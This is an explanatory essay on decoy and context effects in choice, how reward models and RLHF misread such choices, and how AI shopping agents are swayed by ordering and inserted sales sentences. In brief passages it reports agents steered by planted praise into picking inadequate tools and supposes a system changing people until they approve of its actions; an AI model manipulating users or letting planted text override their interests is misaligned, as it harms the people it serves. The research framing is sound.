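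Howes and colleagues tested a fuller version of this idea on Wedell's gambles. In one problem, people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, plus a decoy, either a 78% chance of $10 or a 62% chance of $13. The model reproduced the attraction effect for three kinds of decoy and, correctly, showed no effect for a decoy equally inferior to both gambles. It also predicts the compromise and similarity effects, and smaller attraction effects under time pressure if haste makes people misjudge the order.

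The evidence for the model's predictions about unavailable options is mixed. The model predicts that a superior option that people can't choose will make them less likely to choose the option it resembles, and Soltani and colleagues found this effect. But in an experiment by Jonathan Pettibone and Wedell, such options made people more likely to choose the similar option in four of the five positions tested.

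The defence also depends on where the options come from. In many markets, a laptop that is better in one way is worse in another. Howes and colleagues found that the attraction effect shrinks rapidly when this trade-off is nearly perfect (a correlation stronger than about −0.9), because the order then provides little evidence about which option is best. The order can also be uninformative when a seller designs the options. If a shop creates D by taking B and lowering both ratings, B will beat D however good A is, so the comparison provides no evidence about A. Using the order of the options may therefore help people choose among ordinary products but mislead them when a seller has arranged the menu.

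### Does the effect survive when one option is worth more?

Most experiments on the attraction effect offer two options of about equal value, so people lose nothing by choosing either. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) therefore varied the difference in expected value between the target and the competitor.

In Farmer and colleagues' first experiment, 47 people chose between gambles with expected values of 8, 11, 14 or 17 points. Coloured squares in a grid showed the odds and the prize, and participants could look at only one gamble at a time, for a total of five seconds. The researchers measured how much more often people chose the target than the competitor, using each gamble as the target in turn. They found an attraction effect when the two gambles had the same expected value and when they differed by 3 points,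 but not when they differed by 6 or 9. The result at 3 points depended on excluding five people who often chose the decoy.

The second experiment had no time limit and expressed differences in the gambles' value as percentages, so at 100% the better gamble was worth twice as much as the other. The 143 students either saw the gambles as grids or sentences, or judged which of three rectangles was largest.

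| Display | Equal value | 20% more | 100% more | 300% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | attraction | attraction | attraction, only with exclusions | attraction, only with exclusions |
| Sentences | attraction | attraction | attraction, only with exclusions | no clear effect |
| Rectangles | no clear effect | attraction | no clear effect | reversed |

The reversal for rectangles probably results from inattention. In that condition, people picked the largest rectangle 98.6% of the time, and in 31 of their 35 errors they chose the decoy when the target was the largest.

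Decoys can therefore lead people to choose an option of lower value, mostly when the difference is modest. This is a more serious challenge than a switch between equally valuable options to the idea that people maximise value. But it also fits Howes and colleagues' account, since a large difference is easy to see even with a noisy calculation. A strategy that gives the best results on average can still give a worse result in a particular choice.

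The participants in these experiments received £7 or course credit for taking part, so a poor choice cost them very little. Castillo used real prizes and gave one gamble a 20% higher expected value than the other, for example about £7 against £5.80. The attraction effect still appeared, at roughly half the size reported in earlier studies. However, the gamble with the higher expected value was also riskier, and a cautious person could reasonably prefer the other, so choosing it was not necessarily a mistake.

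### Is there a ranking to get wrong?

We can call a choice of laptop a mistake only if we know what the right choice would have been. Expected value provides a rough standard for gambles, but the usual standard for weighing speed against battery life is the buyer's own preferences. Many psychologists believe that people often construct those preferences while choosing instead of consulting a ranking they already have. If so, the decoy helps create a preference, and there may be no earlier one for it to distort.

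*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) illustrates the problem with a 1990 experiment on coffee mugs. Students who already owned a mug would typically sell it for no less than $7.12, while students who could choose either a mug or money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but we cannot tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

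Many economists respond by trying to recover the preferences a person would have had without errors of attention, memory, reasoning or self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. Under salience theory, one way to do this is to give every attribute its full weight. In the example of the two wines, the purified preference is then a tie. Other economists have proposed a similar correction for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor would take the patient's earlier answers to a survey, remove the estimated effects of loss aversion and misjudged probabilities, and choose according to the corrected preferences.

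Robert Sugden and his co-authors object that this method assumes a consistent chooser inside every person, trapped in a psychological shell that causes the errors. They ask readers to imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise just like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front of the counter. It isn't obvious that SuperReasoner would behave differently, because neither intelligence nor memory determines how much he should want cake. Sugden and his co-authors accept that some choices are clearly mistakes by an external standard, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. Their objection applies where no such standard exists.

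On Howes and colleagues' account, decoys would not affect SuperReasoner's choices between gambles, because he could calculate their expected values exactly. There is no similar calculation for how many points of battery life a point of speed is worth. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's preferences fit together, not how the person reasons. This defence avoids assuming an inner chooser. But ranking laptop A above laptop B in every menu would be as consistent as always ranking B above A, so an adviser can't decide which to recommend from consistency alone.

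### Bernheim and Rangel's criterion

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge what is better for a person without looking for hidden preferences. Their main rule is that x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any of the menus and circumstances that count as evidence. These circumstances include wording, time of choice and position on a shelf.

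Suppose a buyer chooses B when offered A, B and D, but chooses A when offered A, B and F. The buyer has chosen each of A and B when the other was available, so the criterion doesn't rank them. But if the buyer never chooses D when B is available and never chooses F when A is available, the criterion ranks B above D and A above F. An adviser can therefore rule out both decoys but has no grounds for overruling the buyer's choice between A and B.

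The criterion never produces a cyclical ranking, even if the person's choices are cyclical. If it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, the person could not choose anything from a menu of all three, since each option would be worse than another. Such a cycle is therefore impossible as long as the evidence includes that menu and the person chooses something from it. Bernheim and Rangel use a more general version of this argument to prove that a planner who follows their approach can't be exploited by a money pump.

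The main objection is that the criterion often leaves too many options unranked. Infante and colleagues call it "rather unhelpful" when choices depend on context. If one person had both of the typical valuations of the mug, the criterion would rank $8 above the mug and the mug above $2, but it would not rank the mug against $5. A single mistake can also remove a ranking, because B no longer counts as better than D if a buyer once takes D by accident when B is available.

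Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes ranking a person's choice below another available option. They also show that their criterion comes close to the standard one when inconsistencies are small. Farmer and colleagues found that decoys had less influence when the difference in value was large. For gambles, the pairs that the criterion leaves unranked may therefore mostly be close in value, so that a poor choice loses the least value.

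Another reply is to discard choices made in error. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if evidence shows that the person misunderstood the available options, for example because of a failure of attention or memory. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and are hit by a car coming from the right. Stepping into the road doesn't show that these visitors wanted to be hit. Similarly, if a buyer took D because they had misread its battery rating, an economist could discard that choice and again rank B above D.

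This reply is less useful for choosing between A and B. A buyer who takes B after noticing that it beats D has understood the options correctly, and so has one who takes A after noticing that it beats F. An economist could ignore both choices and rely on what the buyer picks when only A and B are available, but would need a reason to think that people understand two laptops better without a third.

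Asking people which of their choices should count doesn't settle whether context effects are mistakes either. When participants in Heydari and colleagues' ventilator study went against the policies they endorsed, their choices were wrong by their own stated standard. But Bernheim and Rangel treat deciding which choices should count as another choice, made in its own circumstances, and see no reason to give it automatic priority.

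## What can an algorithm learn from choices that depend on context?

Shops, streaming services and AI developers use software to estimate what people want from what they choose, and rarely find out first which choices are mistakes. The estimates are usually based on the assumption that people choose better options more often. For example, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many recommender systems show users the items they are most likely to engage with, on the assumption that these are the most rewarding.

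A common method gives each option x a score r(x) and applies the logit form of Luce's rule, in which the option's strength is e^r(x). The software then searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Roboticists call the same rule Boltzmann rationality and use it to infer people's goals from their movements.

Developers of language models use a version for two options. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a prompt and two responses and pick the better response. Developers fit a reward model, a function that scores responses, to these choices, and then train the language model to write responses with high scores. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write as

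P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), which is Luce's rule for two options. The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the scores. With a gap of 0, the predicted split is even. The higher-scoring option's predicted share rises to 73% with a gap of 1 and 88% with a gap of 2.

### What a decoy does to the scores

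Suppose a shop sells laptops A, B and D, and buyers choose them in the proportions 40/58/2. To fit these shares exactly, the logit model must set B's score ln(58/40), or 0.37, above A's. It then predicts that 59% of buyers would choose B if the shop sold only A and B. But the same buyers split evenly when offered only those two, so the gap should be zero. Collecting more choices from the three-laptop menu wouldn't correct this, because it would only narrow the margin of error around 0.37.

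If the shop shows D to only half its customers, 90 of every 200 buyers take A and 108 take B, and the estimated gap falls to 0.18. The estimate therefore depends on both what buyers like and how often the shop showed the decoy. Showing the other half laptop F, a decoy for A, would bring the gap back to zero if the two decoys were equally effective. A researcher can balance the decoys this way, but a shop that uses decoys to sell B won't have balanced records.

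### Near-copies and lost majorities

Annotators who compare two responses at a time never see a third, so this kind of decoy can't affect them. But some systems collect choices from longer lists, such as when a language model suggests several replies and a customer service agent picks one. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) warned early on about fitting Luce's rule to such choices. One of their examples is a version of the red bus problem with pets, in which, under Luce's rule, adding the answer "feline" to "dog" and "cat" takes choices from "dog".

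The same assumption can reward responses that most people don't want. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and each annotator sees two responses of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits its choices evenly between its two, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Luce's rule then scores the minority's response higher by ln(40/30), or 0.29, and a language model trained to maximise the score would learn to write the kind of response the minority prefers.

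Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. They collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. They also used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, with instructions that led it to pick an informative answer about 70% of the time. A reward model fitted to pairs of answers agreed with these choices in about 70% of test cases. One fitted to sets of one short answer and three informative ones agreed in fewer than 50% and tended to score short answers higher. In these sets, the three informative answers share 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23%, against 30% for the short one. Because the experiment used one question and simulated annotators, it demonstrates the mechanism but not how often it causes trouble. Xu and colleagues consider the flaw mild in the usual method, which fits a reward model to pairs and then maximises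 the reward.

Some methods can misrepresent people's preferences even when they learn from choices between only two responses. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the variety of people's preferences, scores each response by the language model's own probability of writing it. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response, and there are 10 possible responses of that kind and 100 of the other. To match the 60/40 split in pairs, each popular response has to be 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. But there are ten times as many unpopular responses, so the model writes a popular one only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because a long answer has many more possible wordings than a short one.

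As a possible remedy, they suggest converting each choice from a longer list into several pairwise choices, though they warn that this may have its own flaws. The conversion fails in the 30/30/40 example if each chosen response counts as beating the two rejected ones. Among 100 annotators, the 40 in the minority then produce 80 wins for their response over the two popular ones, while the 60 in the majority produce only 60 wins over the minority's response. The gap is ln(80/60), which is again 0.29. Complete rankings would solve the problem, because each member of the majority would rank both popular responses above the minority's, giving 120 wins against 80.

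Near-copies are harder to avoid in robotics, where a person can move an arm in infinitely many slightly different ways. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, describe a person who can walk around an obstacle on the left or the right. If all the paths are equally good, adding two more on the right cuts the left path's probability from 50% to 25% in the Boltzmann model, just as a second bus takes commuters from the car. Their repair divides each option's strength by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

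P(x) is proportional to e^r(x) / (sum of s(x, y) over every option y)

Here s measures similarity. If we set it to 1 for identical options and 0 for very different ones, the car in the bus example keeps its strength while each bus loses half, which gives the intuitive shares of 50% for the car and 25% for each bus.

In an online test with 77 people, 47.5% of those who saw one good path on each side chose the left. Among the 37 who saw three good paths on the right, 41% chose the left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23% for this second group, and the repaired model predicted 47.5%. The repaired model was clearly closer, but the group was too small to show that its prediction was right. The repaired model also requires the robot to judge similarity by the same features as the person.

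The repair corrects for the similarity effect but makes the error from decoys worse. Because D is close to B, the formula reduces B's strength and predicts that B's share will fall relative to A's. If s is 0.5 for B and D and zero for the other pairs, the shares of 40/58/2 imply that B's score exceeds A's by ln(1.5 × 58/40), or 0.78, which is twice the original error. An algorithm that corrects for one context effect can therefore misread another, unless its model of choice covers both.

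### Preferences that no single score fits

Pairwise choices can also conflict with one another. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three annotators prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z and two prefer Z to X. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a two-thirds majority when one response scores ln 2, or about 0.69, above the other. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because X would have to score 0.69 above Y, Y 0.69 above Z and Z 0.69 above X. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

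Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how such cycles depend on how finely a reward model distinguishes between responses. If the model's representation omits whatever distinguishes X from Z, the two must get the same score, which hides the cycle but also a real preference. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error has two parts, one from differences the representation omits and the other from preferences that no scores can reconcile. More detail reduces the first but can increase the second by exposing more cycles. Similar results hold for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

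In tests on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail. More detail can't by itself worsen the best possible fit, since a reward function doesn't have to use it, so any rise in total error at high levels of detail probably reflects limited data or imperfect training.

Each annotator in the example has a consistent ranking, so a cycle in pooled data does not show that anyone's preferences depend on context. Raheja and Pochhi note that cycles can also occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons. They describe an alternative called Nash learning, which drops the scores and looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time. In the example, that mix gives X, Y and Z equally often.

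Raheja and Pochhi also cite a proof that pairwise choices are not enough to identify the types of annotator in a mixed group, and that developers would need rankings of at least three responses. Showing annotators only two responses at a time keeps decoys out of the data, but developers then cannot tell whose preferences the scores average.

### Separating values from biases

An algorithm with a realistic model of context effects still has to decide which part of a choice reflects the person's values. Suppose a buyer takes B whenever D is on offer and A whenever F is on offer. Each row of the table gives an explanation that fits this behaviour perfectly.

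| What the buyer values | How the buyer chooses |
|---|---|
| A and B equally | Leans towards a laptop that visibly beats another |
| Having a laptop that visibly beats another on the shelf | Always picks the most valued option |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |
| Avoiding whichever laptop they end up taking | Always picks the least valued option |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents values, and a planner, which turns values into actions and contains all the biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Observing the person in more situations does not help, because the proof already assumes that the algorithm can predict everything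 the person would do.

Preferring simple explanations does not help either. The explanations in the last two rows are absurd, but explanations of this kind are among the shortest because they need no separate account of values and biases. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and always acts against their own wants, also adds almost nothing to its length. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs "normative assumptions" that it cannot get from observation alone. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, as when they take a grimace as a sign of pain.

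Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming resource rationality, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time and mental capacity. This rules out a buyer who always acts against their own wishes. It fits the argument of Howes and colleagues that people rely on the order of options because they cannot calculate values exactly. An algorithm that made this assumption would also give more weight to choices that follow longer deliberation. But deliberation time is an unreliable guide for decoys, since some experiments found that the attraction effect grows when people have more time.

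Once an algorithm has such an assumption, richer data can narrow the possibilities. Randomly varying the menus shows how much each decoy shifts choices, and learned context models can estimate these shifts. But neither method determines which menu's choices reflect a person's preferences, and Bernheim and Rangel's criterion also leaves this question open.

Response times can show how strong a preference is. In an evidence accumulation model, people decide faster when one option is much better. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this to improve reward models. When preferences are strong, choices alone give little information about their strength, because people almost always choose the better option. If two options differ in reward by 5, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people choose the worse one about once in 150 times. If they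 differ by 10, it predicts about once in 22,000, so it takes many choices to distinguish the two cases. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of reward functions, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when an algorithm uses choices alone, but only polynomially when it also uses response times.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) bases its method on the average choice divided by the average decision time. Suppose a choice of B counts as +1 and a choice of A as −1. A buyer who picks B 75% of the time then has an average choice of 0.5. If the decisions take two seconds on average, the ratio is 0.25 per second. In the simplest accumulation model, this ratio is proportional to the strength of the preference.

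*ResponseRank* (2025), which also uses response times to train reward models, cites evidence that people infer the strength of one another's preferences from response times in settings such as bargaining games. But a fast choice does not show where the preference came from. If D makes B easier to justify, buyers may choose B faster, and an algorithm would then infer an even stronger preference for B.

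An algorithm could also ask people why they chose an option. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how far such reasons can be trusted. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. Participants did not notice the swap in 91% of these cases, and some defended the response they had rejected. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

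The experiment shows that people can invent reasons after a choice to fit the answer in front of them. Wu suggests asking them to state their criteria before they choose. The experiment does not show that 91% of annotators' choices are worthless, since a real annotation platform would have recorded the original choice. The participants also could not see the two responses side by side when they explained their choice, and many may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred. Some explanations matched the original choice, although the participant had not reported the swap.

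### Asking the same person again

Asking people the same question more than once is a more direct check. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets in which people rated AI conversations or the harmfulness of prompts on a scale of about 100 points. One person rated an exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. As Ghafouri and colleagues argue, such ratings probably reflect no preference, since the exchange gives people almost nothing to judge.

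The harm ratings also depended on wording. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 281 pairs of ratings, each given by one person to two prompts with the same meaning. The ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of pairs and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave zero to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone who knows little about reactors might have taken the second request for ordinary engineering. The 281 comparisons came from only three pairs of prompts, so the percentages may not apply to other prompts.

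The inconsistencies did not cancel out. More consistent people rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent when the scale leaves little room to vary. The filter may therefore partly select severe judges rather than careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

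Unreliable choices matter most when the two responses are close. Wu deliberately reversed some recorded choices and then trained reward models on them. Reversing 10% lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so an ordinary check might miss the problem. Reversing the 30% of choices with the smallest gaps in score nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Context effects probably concentrate in close choices too, but this test is harsher than real indifference because it reversed all of the choices in the group, and people choosing at random would reverse only about half.

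### Preferences as a target and as evidence

If asking people what they prefer partly creates their answer, an AI system that maximises stated preferences may be pursuing something its developers helped to create. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for this and other reasons. In their view, people construct preferences from more basic values and reasons, such as honesty or health. People first evaluate the options by several standards, then weigh these standards against one another where they can, and then decide. Sometimes they can neither say which of two options is better nor call them equally good. Giving each option a single score cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

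Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general AI assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. A good assistant would not claim to know which option is best in a hard choice, and would help people make an informed decision without manipulating them. They point out that annotators already judge responses by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so the annotators' choices are evidence about those standards rather than the target itself.

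However, changing the target does not remove the problem of context. Annotators rated the reactor prompts for harm, one of the standards they already apply, and their ratings still changed with the wording. Developers who want to know what people expect of a good assistant also have to ask them, and the answers may depend on how the question is asked.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat the effect of asking people about their preferences as one of the things an AI system must manage. They describe quantum models of question order as one attempt to formalise how measurement affects preferences. In their model, a person's preferences at one moment depend on their earlier preferences and beliefs, what the AI system did and how it presented the options. The system tries to improve the person's wellbeing within limits on how it may change them. One limit concerns conflict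 between short-term wants and deeper values, and another is that the person should not later regret the outcome.

Approval in hindsight is a weak test by itself, because a system could pass it by changing people until they approved of whatever it had done. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch that relies on quantities nobody can observe directly, including a person's true wellbeing. Applying it would require separating a person's values from the influences on them, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved impossible without further assumptions.

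Preference data can still be useful despite both criticisms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people's preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better. They accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference for A, which a reward model can reasonably learn. They distinguish this from answers with no preference behind them and from answers that depend on irrelevant features such as presentation order. Developers can look for both problems by repeating a small share of the questions with the wording or order changed.

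## What happens when an AI agent does the choosing?

Software that learns people's preferences can also act on them. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks such as comparing products and buying one. Amazon's Buy for Me completes purchases on other companies' websites, and Meta's Muse can buy things once the user approves. Even an agent with a perfect model of its user's preferences would choose badly if an irrelevant option or a line of sales copy could change its decision.

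### Agents and decoys

In 2023, Itay Itzhak and colleagues found decoy effects in GPT-3 and other language models that are now long out of date. The effects were stronger in models trained to follow instructions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) later tested digital twins, which are language models that predict how a particular person would answer new questions. These twins based their predictions on the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

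The test compared 501 people with their language-model twins. Each made three hypothetical purchases among printers, televisions and phone plans. One choice had two options, another added a decoy, and a third added an extreme option. The researchers wrote new product descriptions, so they could not have been in the model's training data. People showed an attraction effect (p = 0.01), but their twins did not. People showed no compromise effect, and the twins showed the reverse of one, choosing an option less often when the added extreme option made it the middle one.

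This does not mean that the twins were better at resisting decoys, because they chose the target far more often than people did across all the trials. In the study's statistical model, a difference that large would turn an even split into about 94 to 6, which leaves a decoy little room to increase the target's share. The twins also predicted their owners' choices poorly. With two options, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

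The same project tested defaults on 600 people and their twins. Making green electricity the default led more people to choose it but had no clear effect on twins. Making organ donation the default had no clear effect on people but a large effect on twins. Under that default, 88% of twins stayed registered, compared with 61% of people. Context effects in twins can therefore differ from those in the people they simulate.

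### Ratings, order and sales language

Most other tests of agents use two options and change something about one of them. They cannot show a decoy effect, but do show what else influences an agent's choice. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models from 2024 and 2025. Each agent had two similar products open in separate browser tabs and had to put the better one in the basket. In some trials, the researchers added a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" under one product's title.

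The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose a product that had a given feature. The last row comes from 30 people who each made 50 of the same choices.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17 | +62 | +25 | +13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | +47 | +33 | +37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | +49 | +34 | +31 |
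| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| People | +4 | +5 | +9 | +10 |

When the two products had the same rating, price mattered more, and Llama 4 Maverick chose the cheaper one 93 percentage points more often. When rating and price were both equal, the inserted sentences shifted most models' choices by 10 to 60 points. The most effective sentence was a claim that the review site Wirecutter had named the product its top pick.

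Not every effect in the table is evidence of bias, although Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased. The user had stated no preferences, so choosing the better-rated of two similar products was sensible. A recommendation from a review site is also evidence, if it is true. The order effects are harder to defend, since the order in which an agent opens two tabs gives no information about the products. The comparison with people is also imprecise, because only the inserted sentences had a statistically significant effect on the human participants, who were not spending their own money.

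A sentence about the user could cancel some of these influences. When the researchers told agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the effect of expert endorsements almost disappeared. When told that the user valued such recommendations highly, agents followed them almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. A person who values expert advice would probably still reject an endorsed product if it were too expensive.

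Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, argue that the share of choices is a poor measure of how strong such influences are. If an agent already picks the endorsed product nearly every time, a stronger endorsement can't raise that share much. They therefore raised the endorsed product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the agent had chosen the endorsed product at least 95% of the time with each of six kinds of sentence, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

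One of the largest premiums came from framing alone. The researchers described one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and its rival with the equivalent "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". They tested seven models and two product categories, but ran the full set of tests only on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) studied how AI agents choose software tools, such as an email sender, from a directory in which providers write their own descriptions. The main experiments used two small models from 2026, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. The models chose a tool about 43 percentage points more often when four kinds of praise were added to its description. A checkable claim, such as a forecast's resolution, did no better than a single superlative. When two tools had identical descriptions, the models chose the one listed first about 72 points more often. Wang calls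 the preregistered results provisional until independent raters have finished checking the phrases.

Praise also led agents to choose tools that could not do the job. In one task, an email had to go to 120 recipients, and one of the tools could send to only three. Across tasks with such numerical limits, praise for the inadequate tool raised the share of GPT-5.4-nano's choices that went to it from 16% to 51%. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. Listing the limits in separate fields and removing the sales text, which a directory can do with existing agents, raised GPT-5.4-nano's share of correct choices from 49% to 88%.

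### Do agents weigh price and quality as people do?

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) examines whether context affects language models for the same reasons it affects people. Twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 2026, made 140,000 choices between a standard product and a premium one. Before each choice, the researchers described the purchase in a way meant to suggest either pleasure or practicality, such as a treat after a small reward or a routine replacement.

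Every model chose the premium product more often when the description suggested pleasure, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. Describing the purchase as a treat more than tripled premium choices compared with calling it an ordinary purchase. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account raised them by only 36%. This difference makes sense if the models treat the descriptions as information. A user who mentions a treat reveals something about what they want, while a gift card whose balance they can keep is worth about as much as money.

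Sun and colleagues tested the psychological theory that thinking of a purchase as a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. They could measure both changes in ten of the models, with five kinds of description each. Both changes went in the predicted direction in only 26% of these combinations, close to the 25% expected if each direction were random. In 12%, both went the wrong way, and in the other 62%, only one was as predicted. The models chose more premium products, as people do, but usually without the predicted change in how they weighed price and quality. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce the effects of context.

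These results make it risky to assume that an agent shows the same context effects as its user, or that a remedy that works on people will work on agents. The size and direction of an effect also differ between models, so a test of one model is weak evidence about another.

### Shortlists and delegated choices

An agent without any of these weaknesses could still leave some people worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows this with a theoretical model of a market where the AI knows each shopper's preferences and ranks products perfectly. Under assistance, the AI shows the shopper the best two products and the shopper chooses. Under delegation, the AI picks the best product and the shopper can only accept or refuse it.

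The market has a premium, a middle and a basic product. A shopping platform hosts two of them, and without AI, shoppers see only those two. With AI, they can buy any of the three. A shopper's true gain from a product is

θq − p

where q is its quality, p its price and θ what the shopper would pay for one point of quality. When shoppers compare two products, they overweight whichever attribute differs more in proportion, a version of salience theory. If that is price, quality counts for only a fraction δ of its true worth, and the product's apparent gain is δθq − p. Sellers take all this into account when they set prices.

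The table shows what can go wrong by applying the model's price formulas to a shopper who would pay $48 per point of quality. In this example, the products have qualities of 4, 1.3 and 1 and cost nothing to make. The platform hosts the premium and basic products, δ is 0.7, and shoppers' values of θ are spread evenly between $0 and $100.

| | Premium | Middle | Basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the shopper | $192.0 | $62.4 | $48.0 |
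| Price without AI | $112.0 | – | $14.0 |
| True gain without AI | $80.0 | – | $34.0 |
| Apparent gain without AI | $22.4 | – | $19.6 |
| Price with the assistant | $97.4 | $5.9 | $2.3 |
| True gain with the assistant | $94.6 | $56.5 | $45.7 |
| Apparent gain with the assistant | $37.0 | $37.8 | $31.3 |

Without AI, the shopper buys the premium product and gains $80. The assistant correctly shortlists the premium and middle products, and the premium one is now cheaper than before. But its high price looks worse next to the middle product than it did next to the basic one. The shopper buys the middle product and gains $56.50, which is $23.50 less than without AI. Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox, because the AI ranks every product correctly and the shopper is still worse off.

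In this example, about 2% of shoppers lose in this way, while the average gain rises from $102 to $115 because prices fall. A different shortlist would have protected the shoppers who lose. If the assistant had shown the premium product next to the basic one, the apparent gains would have been $37.0 for the premium product and $31.3 for the basic one, and the shopper would have bought the premium product. The worse second option would in effect have been a decoy that helped the shopper. Guo and colleagues leave it to future research to study assistants that plan for the shopper's reaction.

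Assistance can also raise prices. Suppose the platform hosts the premium and middle products. The assistant then shows less keen shoppers the basic and middle products, and keener shoppers the middle and premium products. The middle product's seller must charge both groups the same price, and can sometimes earn more by raising that price and losing the less keen shoppers. This lets the premium seller charge more too.

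### When delegation helps

At fixed prices, delegation cannot hurt shoppers in this model, because the AI always picks the product with the highest true gain. But delegation also changes prices. When price stands out, shoppers undervalue quality, which forces the premium seller to keep its price down. An agent gives quality its full weight, so the seller can charge more. The agent also makes the middle product a new rival, which pushes prices down. Whether prices rise or fall overall depends on how good the middle product is.

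The next table uses the same market with three different qualities for the middle product. The last column is the hosted sellers' revenue per shopper. The platform takes a fixed share of this revenue.

| Who chooses | Middle product's quality | Premium price | Middle price | Basic price | Average gain per shopper | Hosted sellers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper, no AI | – | $112 | – | $14 | $102 | $63 |
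| Shopper, with assistant | 1.3 | $97 | $6 | $2 | $115 | $51 |
| Agent | 1.3 | $139 | $8 | $3 | $93 | $72 |
| Agent | 1.75 | $121 | $17 | $5 | $104 | $66 |
| Agent | 2.5 | $86 | $23 | $5 | $128 | $50 |

When the middle product is barely better than the basic one, it competes weakly, so the premium price rises to $139 and delegation leaves the average shopper $9 worse off than having no AI. At a quality of 2.5, the middle product competes strongly, both hosted prices fall, and every shopper does at least as well as before. At an intermediate quality of 1.75, the platform gains and so do shoppers on average.

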